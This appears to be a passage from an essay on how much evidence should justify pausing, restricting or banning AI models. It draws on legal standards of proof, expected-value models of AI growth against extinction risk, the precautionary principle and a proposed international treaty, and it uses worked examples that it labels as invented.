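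Licensing AI models would also influence what companies build. A developer that expects a refusal may put more work into safeguards, or it may abandon a useful project before any regulator sees it. Kaplow adds that a high standard of proof can be valuable where a government might use the law against its opponents. A government that could pause models on weak evidence might misuse that power against a company that had annoyed a minister, so the cost of a false alarm should include that risk.

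### Preventive detention

The legal decision most like a pause is detaining someone for what they might do. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, imagines a court that can send repeat violent offenders to a treatment facility for up to two years, and asks how likely another violent crime must be before the court may do so.

Jellema gives each outcome a value from 0 (best) to −1 (worst), puts the values into the four-outcome formula, and then changes them:

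| Outcome | First value | Revised value |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a harmless person free | 0 | 0 |
| Detaining a dangerous person | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| Detaining a harmless person | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Leaving a dangerous person free | −1 | −1 |
| **Resulting threshold** | **about 10%** | **about 52%** |

The first threshold is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.95), or about 0.095. Jellema rejects it as "far too low", because the court could then detain people on slight suspicion. About nine in ten people detained at exactly that threshold would have committed no violent crime. The revised threshold is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.65), or about 0.52, which Jellema finds more reasonable.

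Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium. A person goes back and forth between general assumptions and judgements about particular cases, changing either until they agree. Someone who already wants a threshold of 50% can keep adjusting the assumptions until they produce it. Jellema had named a threshold of around 50% before doing the calculation.

But the change was reasonable. The original ten-to-one ratio came from the psychologist John Monahan, who compared three days of commitment with a killing. Jellema's facility holds people for up to two years, and most violent crimes are not killings. Both facts make a false alarm worse relative to a missed harm, so the threshold should rise.

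But neither fact shows that the new figure should be −0.7. If we keep Jellema's other assumptions, the threshold is 40% when detaining a harmless person is half as bad as leaving a dangerous one free, and 67% when the two are equally bad. There were reasons to change the figure in that direction, but the size of the change was chosen to fit a desired threshold. A fairer test would be to ask people whether two years of needless detention is 70% as bad as the crime it was meant to prevent, without telling them which threshold their answer implies.

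The same check would be useful for AI. A company could always find costs of error that justify releasing its model, and a campaigner could find costs that justify a pause. Working backwards from the desired answer would be harder if both had to write down their costs before anyone calculated the threshold, and then use the same costs for the next model.

Jellema's 50% threshold does not apply directly to pausing a model, because detention takes away a person's liberty and marks that person as dangerous, while delaying a release does neither. Jellema also notes that regular reviews make wrongful detention less harmful, because a court can correct its mistake early. For the same reason, a mistaken pause does less harm if it ends automatically after three months unless the regulator renews it, so the threshold for such a pause is lower.

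Asking the people affected would not settle the costs either. Jellema describes a survey about physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. A false alarm there means restraining a patient needlessly, and a missed harm means failing to restrain one who needed it. The median former patient thought one false alarm was as bad as 141 missed harms, which gives a threshold of 99.3% in the two-error formula. The median psychiatrist thought one missed harm was as bad as seven false alarms, which gives a threshold of 12.5%.

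Each group gave more weight to the error it was more likely to suffer. We should expect the same from a patient waiting for a drug and a public health official preparing for an epidemic. In another study, judges' thresholds for short-term psychiatric commitment ranged from 1% to 56%.

One response is to let the standard vary with the case. Ross notes that criminal courts use the same standard of proof for stealing a chocolate bar as for a violent killing. Lillquist would let jurors adjust the standard to the stakes, and thinks the vagueness of "reasonable doubt" helps them do that. Jellema's figures imply that a proper threshold for preventive detention could be 9% if a few days of detention might prevent a murder, and 91% if two years might prevent a minor assault. But a standard that can mean anything between 9% and 91% gives a judge no guidance. Jellema suggests setting several narrower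 standards, or telling judges which costs and benefits to weigh.

### Choosing among several actions

A court usually decides between two verdicts, but an AI developer or regulator can also choose monitoring or restricted release. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin would allow detention only when nothing less intrusive can reduce the risk enough. Comparing the expected costs of the options gives a similar result without a separate rule.

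Every figure in the following example is invented. If the feared danger is real, plain release causes 1,000 units of harm. Each precaution removes a share of that harm but has a cost, which users and the developer bear whether or not the danger is real. The last four columns show the cost of the precaution plus the expected remaining harm, at four credences that the danger is real. The lowest total in each column is in bold.

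| Action | Cost | Harm removed | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain release | 0 | 0% | **1** | 10 | 100 | 300 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 20% | 1.8 | **9** | 81 | 241 |
| Restricted release | 20 | 60% | 20.4 | 24 | **60** | 140 |
| Pause | 100 | 90% | 100.1 | 101 | 110 | **130** |

To find where one action overtakes another, divide the extra cost by the extra harm it would remove if the danger were real:

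- Monitoring instead of plain release: 1 / 200 = 0.5%.
- Restricted release instead of monitoring: (20 − 1) / 400 = 4.75%.
- A pause instead of restricted release: (100 − 20) / 300 = 26.7%.

The same rule applies to monitoring. C is 1, and L is 199 because monitoring prevents 200 units of harm but still costs 1.

Leaving out the middle options would change the answer. A regulator that compared only plain release and a pause would pause at any credence above 100/900, or 11.1%. At a credence of 15%, it would therefore choose a pause, with an expected cost of 115, over plain release, at 150, and miss restricted release, at 80. An argument for a pause must therefore show that it is better than the middle options as well as better than doing nothing.

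The thresholds are sensitive to the figures. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest:

| Change | Monitor above | Restrict above | Pause above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 4.75% | 26.7% |
| The harm costs 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.475% | 2.67% |
| The pause costs 300 | 0.5% | 4.75% | 93.3% |
| Tests during the pause are worth 40 | 0.5% | 4.75% | 13.3% |
| Restricted release removes only 30% | 0.5% | Never | 14.1% |
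| The pause removes only 65% | 0.5% | 4.75% | Never |

A pause might cost 300 units if it delayed an important medicine. If the developer used the time to run tests worth 40 units, the net cost of the pause would fall from 100 units to 60.

In the row where restricted release removes only 30% of the harm, perhaps because attackers can easily steal a vetted user's account, restricted release is never the best choice, so the regulator should go straight from monitoring to a pause at 14.1%. Better vetting would therefore raise the threshold for a pause, which gives a company that wants to avoid pauses a reason to invest in vetting.

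The last row could describe a developer whose rivals are about to release similar models. Pausing then reduces harm by only 50 units more than restricted release does, but loses an extra 80 units. Even certainty about the danger would not justify the pause. An agreement under which the rivals also paused might restore the 90% reduction in harm and bring the threshold back to 26.7%. So two people can agree about how dangerous a model is and still disagree about pausing it, because they expect different behavior from the rivals.

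With the opening case's invented risk of just under one in a thousand and a harm of 1,000 units, even monitoring is not worthwhile. A pause would become the best choice only if the harm exceeded about 281,000 units, or roughly 2,800 times the cost of the pause. That ratio is conceivable for a mass-casualty epidemic, so models that weigh economic growth against extinction must include an estimate of the ratio.

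### How sure to be of the probability itself

So far the regulator has needed only a credence. Some American laws on committing people to psychiatric care require more, because a court must find beyond reasonable doubt that the person is likely to do substantial harm. These laws set both how probable the harm must be and how sure the court must be of that probability. Adding the second standard might stop a regulator from closing down a product because of an official's guess.

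Monahan and the law professor David Wexler, who described such laws in 1978, took the requirement to apply to facts that a court can check. Statisticians might know how often people of a certain age, diagnosis and criminal record become violent. The state would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person in question belongs to that group. For an AI model, the regulator would have to prove the test scores and the failure of the safeguards, then apply the rate at which similar systems have caused harm, but nobody has such a rate for AI catastrophes.

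Jellema also discusses a later proposal by Vars, who interprets the second standard statistically, as requiring a court to be 90% confident that the true risk is at least 50%. For one existing method of predicting reoffending, Vars calculated that the court could be this confident only when the predicted risk was 65% or more. A less accurate method would require a larger margin above 50%.

Slobogin calls the two-part standard a possible "sleight of hand". The words "beyond reasonable doubt" suggest that the person will almost certainly offend, when the court may have found only that the chance is a little over half. A regulator that says it is "95% confident of a serious risk" could mislead people in the same way if the serious risk is a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, so it should publish both its confidence and the probability of harm.

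A person's starting credence can matter as much as the evidence. In Günther's example, the same evidence brings a judge who began at 13% to 91%, but one who began at 12% to only 84%. With a threshold of 90%, they would reach opposite verdicts. *Reasonable Doubt and Reasonable Priors* (2025) proposes that jurors ask whether any reasonable starting credence, including ones they do not share, would leave enough doubt to acquit. This test protects defendants well, but AI experts' starting credences differ so much that it would probably leave reasonable doubt about almost every claim of danger and almost every claim of safety.

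A second standard can also block a precaution that would clearly reduce expected losses. Suppose the threshold for a pause is 0.1%, because the possible harm is enormous. A regulator gives 80% credence to a theory that the model poses no risk and 20% to a theory that the risk is 5%. Its overall credence in the harm is 20% of 5%, or 1%, which is ten times the threshold. Yet it is only 20% sure that the risk exceeds 0.1%, so a rule requiring 90% confidence would forbid the pause.

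If the rule instead required the developer to be 90% confident that the risk was below 0.1%, it would forbid the release on the same evidence, because the developer is only 80% confident. Jellema notes that uncertainty about a probability gives as much reason to revise it upwards as downwards, so uncertainty alone does not favour either side.

As with the untested coin, the amount of evidence behind a probability matters only when there is time to learn more. A regulator that must decide immediately should act on its overall credence of 1%. If there is time, a good test of which theory is correct would move that credence to either 0% or 5%. A sensible rule would allow a short pause at a credence of 1% and require stronger evidence to extend it.

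## Expected-value models of AI's benefits and dangers

The thresholds in the last worked example used invented costs. Economists have tried to replace some of these with observed figures, such as how much people pay to avoid a risk of death. Their expected-value models weigh AI's benefits against the chance that it kills everyone. The highest acceptable risk in these models ranges from below 1% to 97%, mainly because the modellers value different things.

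### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate. Each year of use also carries a 1% chance that the AI kills everyone. Using these two illustrative figures, Jones asks how many years society should run the AI.

Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, c today's consumption per person, and u the wellbeing that consumption brings, with death counted as zero. After T years, expected wellbeing is proportional to

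e^(−δT) × u(c × e^(gT)).

The first part is the chance of surviving and the second is how well off the survivors are. Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as

value of a year of life / a year's consumption < g / δ.

Judging by what people pay to avoid risks, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or about six times average consumption. With a yearly risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, which is more than six, so society should switch the AI on. With a risk of 2%, g/δ is 5, which is less than six, so society should never switch it on. The threshold for refusing the AI altogether is therefore 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year.

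How long to run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people, which economists measure with γ (gamma). At γ = 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit, but at γ = 2 wellbeing has a ceiling. When Jones fits the model to the value of life, a person today has 6 units of wellbeing out of a possible 7, so even infinite wealth would add only one unit.

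| γ | Years to run the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

In the 40-year gamble, a 55-fold rise in consumption lifts wellbeing from 6 to 10 if γ = 1. A 67% chance of 10 is worth 6.7, which beats a certain 6. If γ = 2, the same rise lifts wellbeing only to 6.98, and a 67% chance of that is worth 4.7, less than the certain 6. Economists mostly use values of γ above 1, which favours caution. But poor people gain much more from extra income than rich people do, so they have more reason to accept the risk.

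AI might also help people live longer. In a second model, Jones has society take the whole risk at once and asks for the highest risk worth accepting:

highest acceptable risk = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare if AI goes well).

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
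| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

"Longer lives" means that AI halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. At γ = 2, this raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%, far more than infinite wealth does. Extra money soon stops adding much to wellbeing, but in this model, apart from discounting, an extra year of life is worth as much at age 150 as at age 50.

These cutoffs apply to a choice between using AI now and never using it. Jones points out that society might do better to delay until the risk has fallen as far as it can. The model also treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. The many people who think extinction is much worse should set a lower cutoff.

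### Spending on safety instead of stopping

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will go ahead and asks what share of national income, s, people should spend on making it safer. The best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life.

American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of average consumption. Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction and that raising spending by 1% would cut that risk by a relative 0.01%. Optimal spending in his model is then about 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of income. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its income during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of around 0.3%.

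A fuller version of the model gives spending of 15.8% of income a year for ten years, or 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%. It assumes that spending could remove at most half the risk, and that spending a whole year's income would remove a quarter.

Setting spending to zero in Jones's equation shows that some safety spending is justified once the risk exceeds about 0.24%. In the earlier model, the threshold for halting AI at the same γ was 4.9%, about twenty times higher. The 0.24% threshold depends heavily on how well safety spending works, which nobody has measured. If it worked a tenth as well, the threshold would be 2.4%.

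### Slow adoption when there may be no way back

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) models a society that adopts AI one industry at a time and learns as it goes. It assumes an initial 20% probability that AI will turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half the industries using AI by then cannot return to the old technology, and they suffer yearly damage worth one to five times their output.

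Every year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming. On these figures, the credence falls from 20% to 8.4% after 20 quiet years and to 3.3% after 40. An industry should adopt AI once the yearly gain exceeds

credence in disaster × yearly chance that it strikes × chance of being stuck × lifetime loss if stuck.

Suppose AI is already 20% more productive than the old technology in an industry where a disaster would do damage equal to three times output. Under the formula, adopting AI is justified when the credence in disaster is below 3.6% if AI improves by 2.6% a year, or below 0.64% if it improves by 3.8% a year.

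In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster improvement in AI can justify slower adoption, because a more capable AI does more damage when people misuse it, and the damage keeps growing for as long as an industry is stuck using it. They discount the future at 4% a year, so with growth of 3.8% even very distant losses count almost in full. In their examples, full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. When the damage is smaller than what AI produces, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

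Companies would adopt AI too early, because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing AI use, or keeping AI out of the most dangerous industries until the risk looks low. The economist Joshua Gans finds that making companies pay for the harm they cause often works better than restricting them beforehand. But nobody could sue after human extinction, and a large epidemic would cost more than any company could pay.

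Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how few industries use AI. This assumption favors waiting, because society learns just as much while it waits. They acknowledge that people might learn more from early use.

### What a pause is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. A safe model would bring 50 units of benefit in each of two periods, while a dangerous one would bring no benefit and do 600 units of permanent harm. These figures are invented.

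| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 | 30 |
| Never release | – | 0 |
| Pause, learn nothing, then release | 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 600 | −15 |
| Pause, run a perfect test, release if safe | 0.9 × 50 | 45 |
| Pause, run a flawed test, release if it passes | 0.81 × 50 − 0.02 × 600 | 28.5 |
| Try it on 5% of users, then release if safe | 0.9 × 52.5 − 0.1 × 30 | 44.25 |

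The flawed test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. It is slightly too weak to justify the pause. A test that caught 90% of dangerous models would raise the value to 34.5 and make the pause worthwhile.

The threshold also depends on whether the developer can learn more by waiting. If no test exists, the developer should hold the model back only when the probability it assigns to danger exceeds 100/700, or 14.3%. If a perfect test will be available one period later, it should pause whenever that probability exceeds 50/650, or 7.7%.

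Sometimes people can learn about a danger only by using the model. They would then learn nothing from a pause, and a small trial is the better choice if the harm grows with the number of users. If a single malicious user could cause all 600 units of harm, the trial would be worth −12.75, and releasing now would be better.

Rivals can also make a pause worthless. Suppose users adopt whichever model comes out first. If a rival is certain to release an equally dangerous one during the pause, the developer gains nothing by waiting. If the chance is 50%, the gain from pausing for the perfect test falls from 15 units to 7.5. If the rival's model is also 15% likely to be dangerous instead of 10%, pausing has an expected value of only 20 units, less than releasing now. This is a good argument for pausing together with rivals, but a developer that believes its own model is the safest can also use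 it to justify releasing now.

### When to launch a superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will die without better medicine. If such an AI could give people the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for life, they would live about 1,400 more years on average, instead of 40. Launching it now gives a longer expected life than never launching it if

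(1 − risk of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. If people discounted future years by 3% a year, it would be about 44%, even with the 1,400-year lifespan.

Most of the paper is about whether to wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it would cut the risk of catastrophe by more than roughly the yearly chance of dying from other causes multiplied by the chance that a launch now would go well. The chance of a good launch matters because anyone who dies while waiting loses only a chance of the longer life, and that chance is small when the risk is high. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, had used similar reasoning to conclude that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The table shows Bostrom's waiting times without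 discounting and the launch thresholds that follow from his assumptions.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

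The acceptable risk therefore depends mostly on how fast safety research is progressing. If the risk is 10%, it makes sense to launch if another year of research would barely reduce it, but to wait if another year would halve it.

Bostrom makes waiting look more harmful than it is by turning 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. He also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people alive are still far from old age. The lower rate is the right one for a short delay. If safety research removes 10% of the risk a year, using that rate cuts the launch threshold from 19% to about 6%.

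The long lifespan accounts for much of the rest of the result. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so he tests a version in which later years count for slightly less, which lengthens most of the waits only a little. Someone who would refuse the coin flip even at much better odds should accept far less risk than his main figures imply, and should also doubt Jones's 29%.

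Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly towards that system and then pausing for months or a few years before full release, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a version of his model with safety tests, good results bring the launch forward and bad ones delay it. The simulated tests are weak, since a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five, and they improve the expected outcome by at most 3.6%. They would not improve it at all if the developer had already decided to launch regardless of the results.

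Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early for anyone to learn much from it, push the work into secret military projects, or become permanent. A leading developer could avoid some of these problems by pausing alone until a competitor caught up, but he estimates that today's leads are only a few months.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The details of such models can mislead. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include the option of pausing, and a correction in August 2025 reported that a coding error had hidden cases in which a pause was the best choice.

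### Whose welfare counts

Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are already alive. When the risk of catastrophe is fairly low, a one-year pause is worthwhile for them if it cuts that risk by about 0.7 of a percentage point, because about that share of them would die during the year. If every future generation counts equally and humanity could last another million years, a year's delay loses a millionth of the future, so the pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.0001 of a percentage point. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays can be right if they make extinction less likely.

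In Jones's model, with infinite wealth and γ = 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives. The second result assumes that people would never live that long without taking the gamble. If a safer AI could provide the same medicine a century later, the delay would be a small part of a very long future.

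People alive today also differ in how much risk they should accept. On Bostrom's assumptions, with safety research removing 10% of the risk a year, someone with five years to live should want to launch once the risk is below about 65%. Someone with 60 years left should wait until it is below 13%. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose.

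Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes, so governments can act without first settling what they owe to people a million years from now. They say that counting all future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government could not demand. Jones's spending figures support their case for more spending, because his main calculation gives future generations no weight.

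### Very small probabilities

If the future could contain a vast number of people, a tiny chance of saving it can outweigh everything else in an expected-value calculation. Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) makes fun of this kind of reasoning. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with a huge reward, produced by magic. Pascal thinks this almost impossible, but whatever tiny probability he names, the mugger can promise a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

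One solution is to ignore probabilities below some level. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die on a given day, because such a man does not worry about that risk. The philosopher Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), puts his own cutoff near one in two quadrillion.

A probability cutoff can fail when small risks add up. If a developer makes 1,000 releases, each with a one in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, every release falls below Buffon's cutoff, but together they carry a risk of almost 5%. The cutoff would have to apply to the whole series, and someone would have to decide which releases belong to the series.

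Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that we should accept even the strange results of expected-value reasoning, because the alternatives are worse. For example, someone who rejects those results may have to let a choice depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which nothing we do now can affect.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard it is to weigh tiny chances of enormous benefits. They describe a dying woman who is sure of one more year of life. She may swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then that for a slightly smaller chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers her chance of getting it by a thousandth. After 50,000 swaps she is almost certain to die at once. If she stops somewhere, she turns down ten times as much life to avoid a very slight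 loss of probability. If she approves of every swap but not of the final result, her preferences are inconsistent. Beckstead and Thomas conclude only that every way of resolving the paradox has a serious drawback, not that she should keep swapping.

The journalist Tom Chivers felt the same discomfort about AI. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists a 2021 interview whose title quotes him as saying "it feels as if I'm in Pascal's mugging". But the probabilities in this dispute are usually far too large for the comparison. AI researchers in one large survey gave median estimates of 5% or 10% for extinction or a similar disaster. Even the invented risk for the developer's model, just under one in a thousand, is nearly two trillion times Monton's cutoff. It is also about eight times an American's yearly chance of dying in a road accident, a risk that people wear seat belts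 to reduce.

The chance that one person's action makes the difference is much smaller. Suppose $10 billion of safety research would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A $1,000 donation would then cut it by about one in a billion, which would save about eight lives in expectation in a population of eight billion. This differs from Pascal's mugging because the donor contributes a small share of a large effect, as a voter does in an election.

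The problem does arise when an argument depends entirely on the size of the stakes. A one in a quadrillion chance of extinction amounts to 0.000008 expected deaths if only people alive today count, which nobody needs to act on, but a quadrillion if 10^30 future people count, which would justify banning almost anything. Arguments for rapid development can have the same problem. In Jones's model, when γ is 1 or below, any chance of infinite wealth justifies any risk of extinction short of certainty, a result he finds unappealing. No test could tell whether releasing a model or withholding it carries a one in a quadrillion chance of ending humanity, so a claim about a probability that small gives a regulator no reason to choose either.

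## The precautionary principle applied to AI

An expected-value calculation needs a probability, and people disagree widely about the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Supporters of the precautionary principle want people to act before such disagreements are settled. The principle grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), reports that versions of the principle had appeared in at least fourteen international documents.

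### Harm, evidence and response

Each version of the precautionary principle specifies how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be, and what people should then do. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls these three parts the "tripod" in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. The table compares two well-known versions with a stricter one that the law professor Richard Stewart described.

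| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Any threat to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
| Stewart's prohibitory version | Substantial harm | An uncertain potential for harm | A ban, unless supporters show that there is no appreciable risk |

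The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference, bars governments from postponing cost-effective measures just because scientists are not certain. It doesn't specify whether a 1% chance of harm is enough to act on or whether the chance must be 60%. Because the measures must be cost-effective, the threshold is lower for a cheap filter on an AI system than for a pause in AI development.

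The Wingspread Statement, written at a meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists in Wisconsin, sets a much lower threshold. It covers any threat of harm, even a minor one, and does not mention cost. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, but does not specify what the developer must prove. Under Stewart's prohibitory version, the developer must show that there is no "appreciable" risk. If that means a risk below one in ten thousand, the developer in the opening case could not release its model, because the risk invented for that case is just under one in a thousand.

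Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, like the Rio Declaration's. They are useful against people who demand certainty, as nearly a fifth of Americans did in a 1998 poll about global warming. He suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

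The feared harm from AI includes human extinction, which is easily severe enough to trigger the precautionary principle, but whether the evidence is sufficient is disputed. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on whether states must regulate AI, classes extinction among the risks whose existence scientists dispute. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, expresses doubt that there is enough scientific knowledge to trigger the principle and concludes that the principle will "probably not" help.

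Evidence of an AI risk only has to be strong enough to justify the particular response being considered. Evidence that a model answers virology questions better than experts do is enough to justify filtering those questions, regardless of what scientists think about the risk of extinction from AI.

The principle still needs a minimum threshold, or it would apply to any imaginable disaster. Hopster, who writes about precaution and climate change, finds that scholars on all sides require a realistic possibility of harm. Deciding what is realistic takes a rough judgement of probability, so no version of the principle can avoid probabilities entirely.

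### When nobody can supply a reliable probability

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to state a version of the precautionary principle that critics could not call reckless. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Gardiner's example. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows the odds. Under the maximin rule, one chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here is B.

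If the chance of the bullet were one in ten million, A might be the better choice. Gardiner therefore applies the rule only under three conditions, which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- There are no reliable probabilities.
- The person choosing cares little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to an outcome that nobody could accept.

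Advanced AI partly meets the condition about probabilities. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. Phillips-Robins (2022) disagrees in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, arguing that a regulator has to treat the danger as large or small, just as someone deciding whether to eat out during a Covid outbreak does. Sunstein thinks this proves little, because we could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, and those would not necessarily be a good guide.

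Both can be right about different claims. A developer can test how much a model helps novices, but nobody can test how often superintelligence causes human extinction. Even for extinction, people may be able to agree on a range, such as 1% to 20%. In Jones's models, safety spending becomes worthwhile above a risk of about 0.24%, so some spending is justified anywhere in that range. His threshold for never using the AI is 4.9%, assuming fast growth and no gain in lifespan. That falls inside the range, so people would need a narrower estimate to make that decision.

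The condition about gains is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. It may hold for wealth, as in the more cautious versions of Jones's model, but not for medicine, because a patient with an incurable cancer cares a great deal about what AI might add to the guaranteed minimum. The condition is easier to meet if a restriction covers only the most powerful general systems and leaves specialised medical AI alone, though how much easier depends on how many of the cures need the general systems.

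Extinction meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, but the cautious option must also avoid it. In Steel's summary of Gardiner, the precaution has to guarantee that the catastrophe won't happen. If one company pauses, another may still build the dangerous system. Both of the first company's options then have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives it no reason to pause, even if pausing would halve the risk.

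Critics also object that Gardiner's version is trivial, because nearly every rule recommends a precaution that costs almost nothing and certainly prevents a catastrophe. Steel adds that agreement in this easy case does not show which rule to follow when precautions are expensive. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's rule even matches people's intuitions about the standard environmental cases.

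The rule's record is another reason to apply it carefully. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops met his conditions, and the philosopher Jon Elster had earlier used similar reasoning against nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples look worse in hindsight and takes them as a warning about applying the rule to particular technologies.

### How improbable a disaster must be before we can ignore it

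The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the simpler principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Hospitals already follow this principle when they treat many emergency room patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than treating a false alarm.

Price's main example is the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the shuttle's booster rockets warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. The company's managers at first recommended a delay but gave way after a NASA official said he was "appalled". NASA's management told investigators that it aimed for a risk of one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while NASA's engineers put the risk nearer one in 100.

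Seven people died on Challenger, and an AI catastrophe could kill eight billion, so Price looks for a stricter standard in commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in 10 million per flight. He calls this a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species.

The figure of one in 10 million per flight is unusable as a standard for releasing AI models. If a disaster has not happened in n trials, the upper bound on its probability is about 3/n at 95% confidence, so showing that the risk per release was below one in 10 million would take 30 million releases without a catastrophe. It is also unclear whether the AI equivalent of a flight is a model, a year of use or a single conversation.

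Price makes a much better case about when to take a risk seriously. He criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about a future "AI doomsday" and dismissed such warnings as fearmongering. Being 99% sure is enough for most purposes, but an expert who is 99% sure that AI cannot cause extinction still leaves room for a 1% risk, which is 100,000 times Price's limit. People who want to drop the subject therefore need far more certainty than people who want to study it. The threshold for studying a risk can be so low because study does little harm if the worry turns out to be groundless. Price's argument does not show that the threshold for a ban is equally low.

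### A treaty based on a 10% chance of extinction

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence with anything like current methods. They write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable" and should be enough to motivate a global halt, possibly for decades.

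The proposed treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval. Inspectors would monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing models. The 10^24 limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations.

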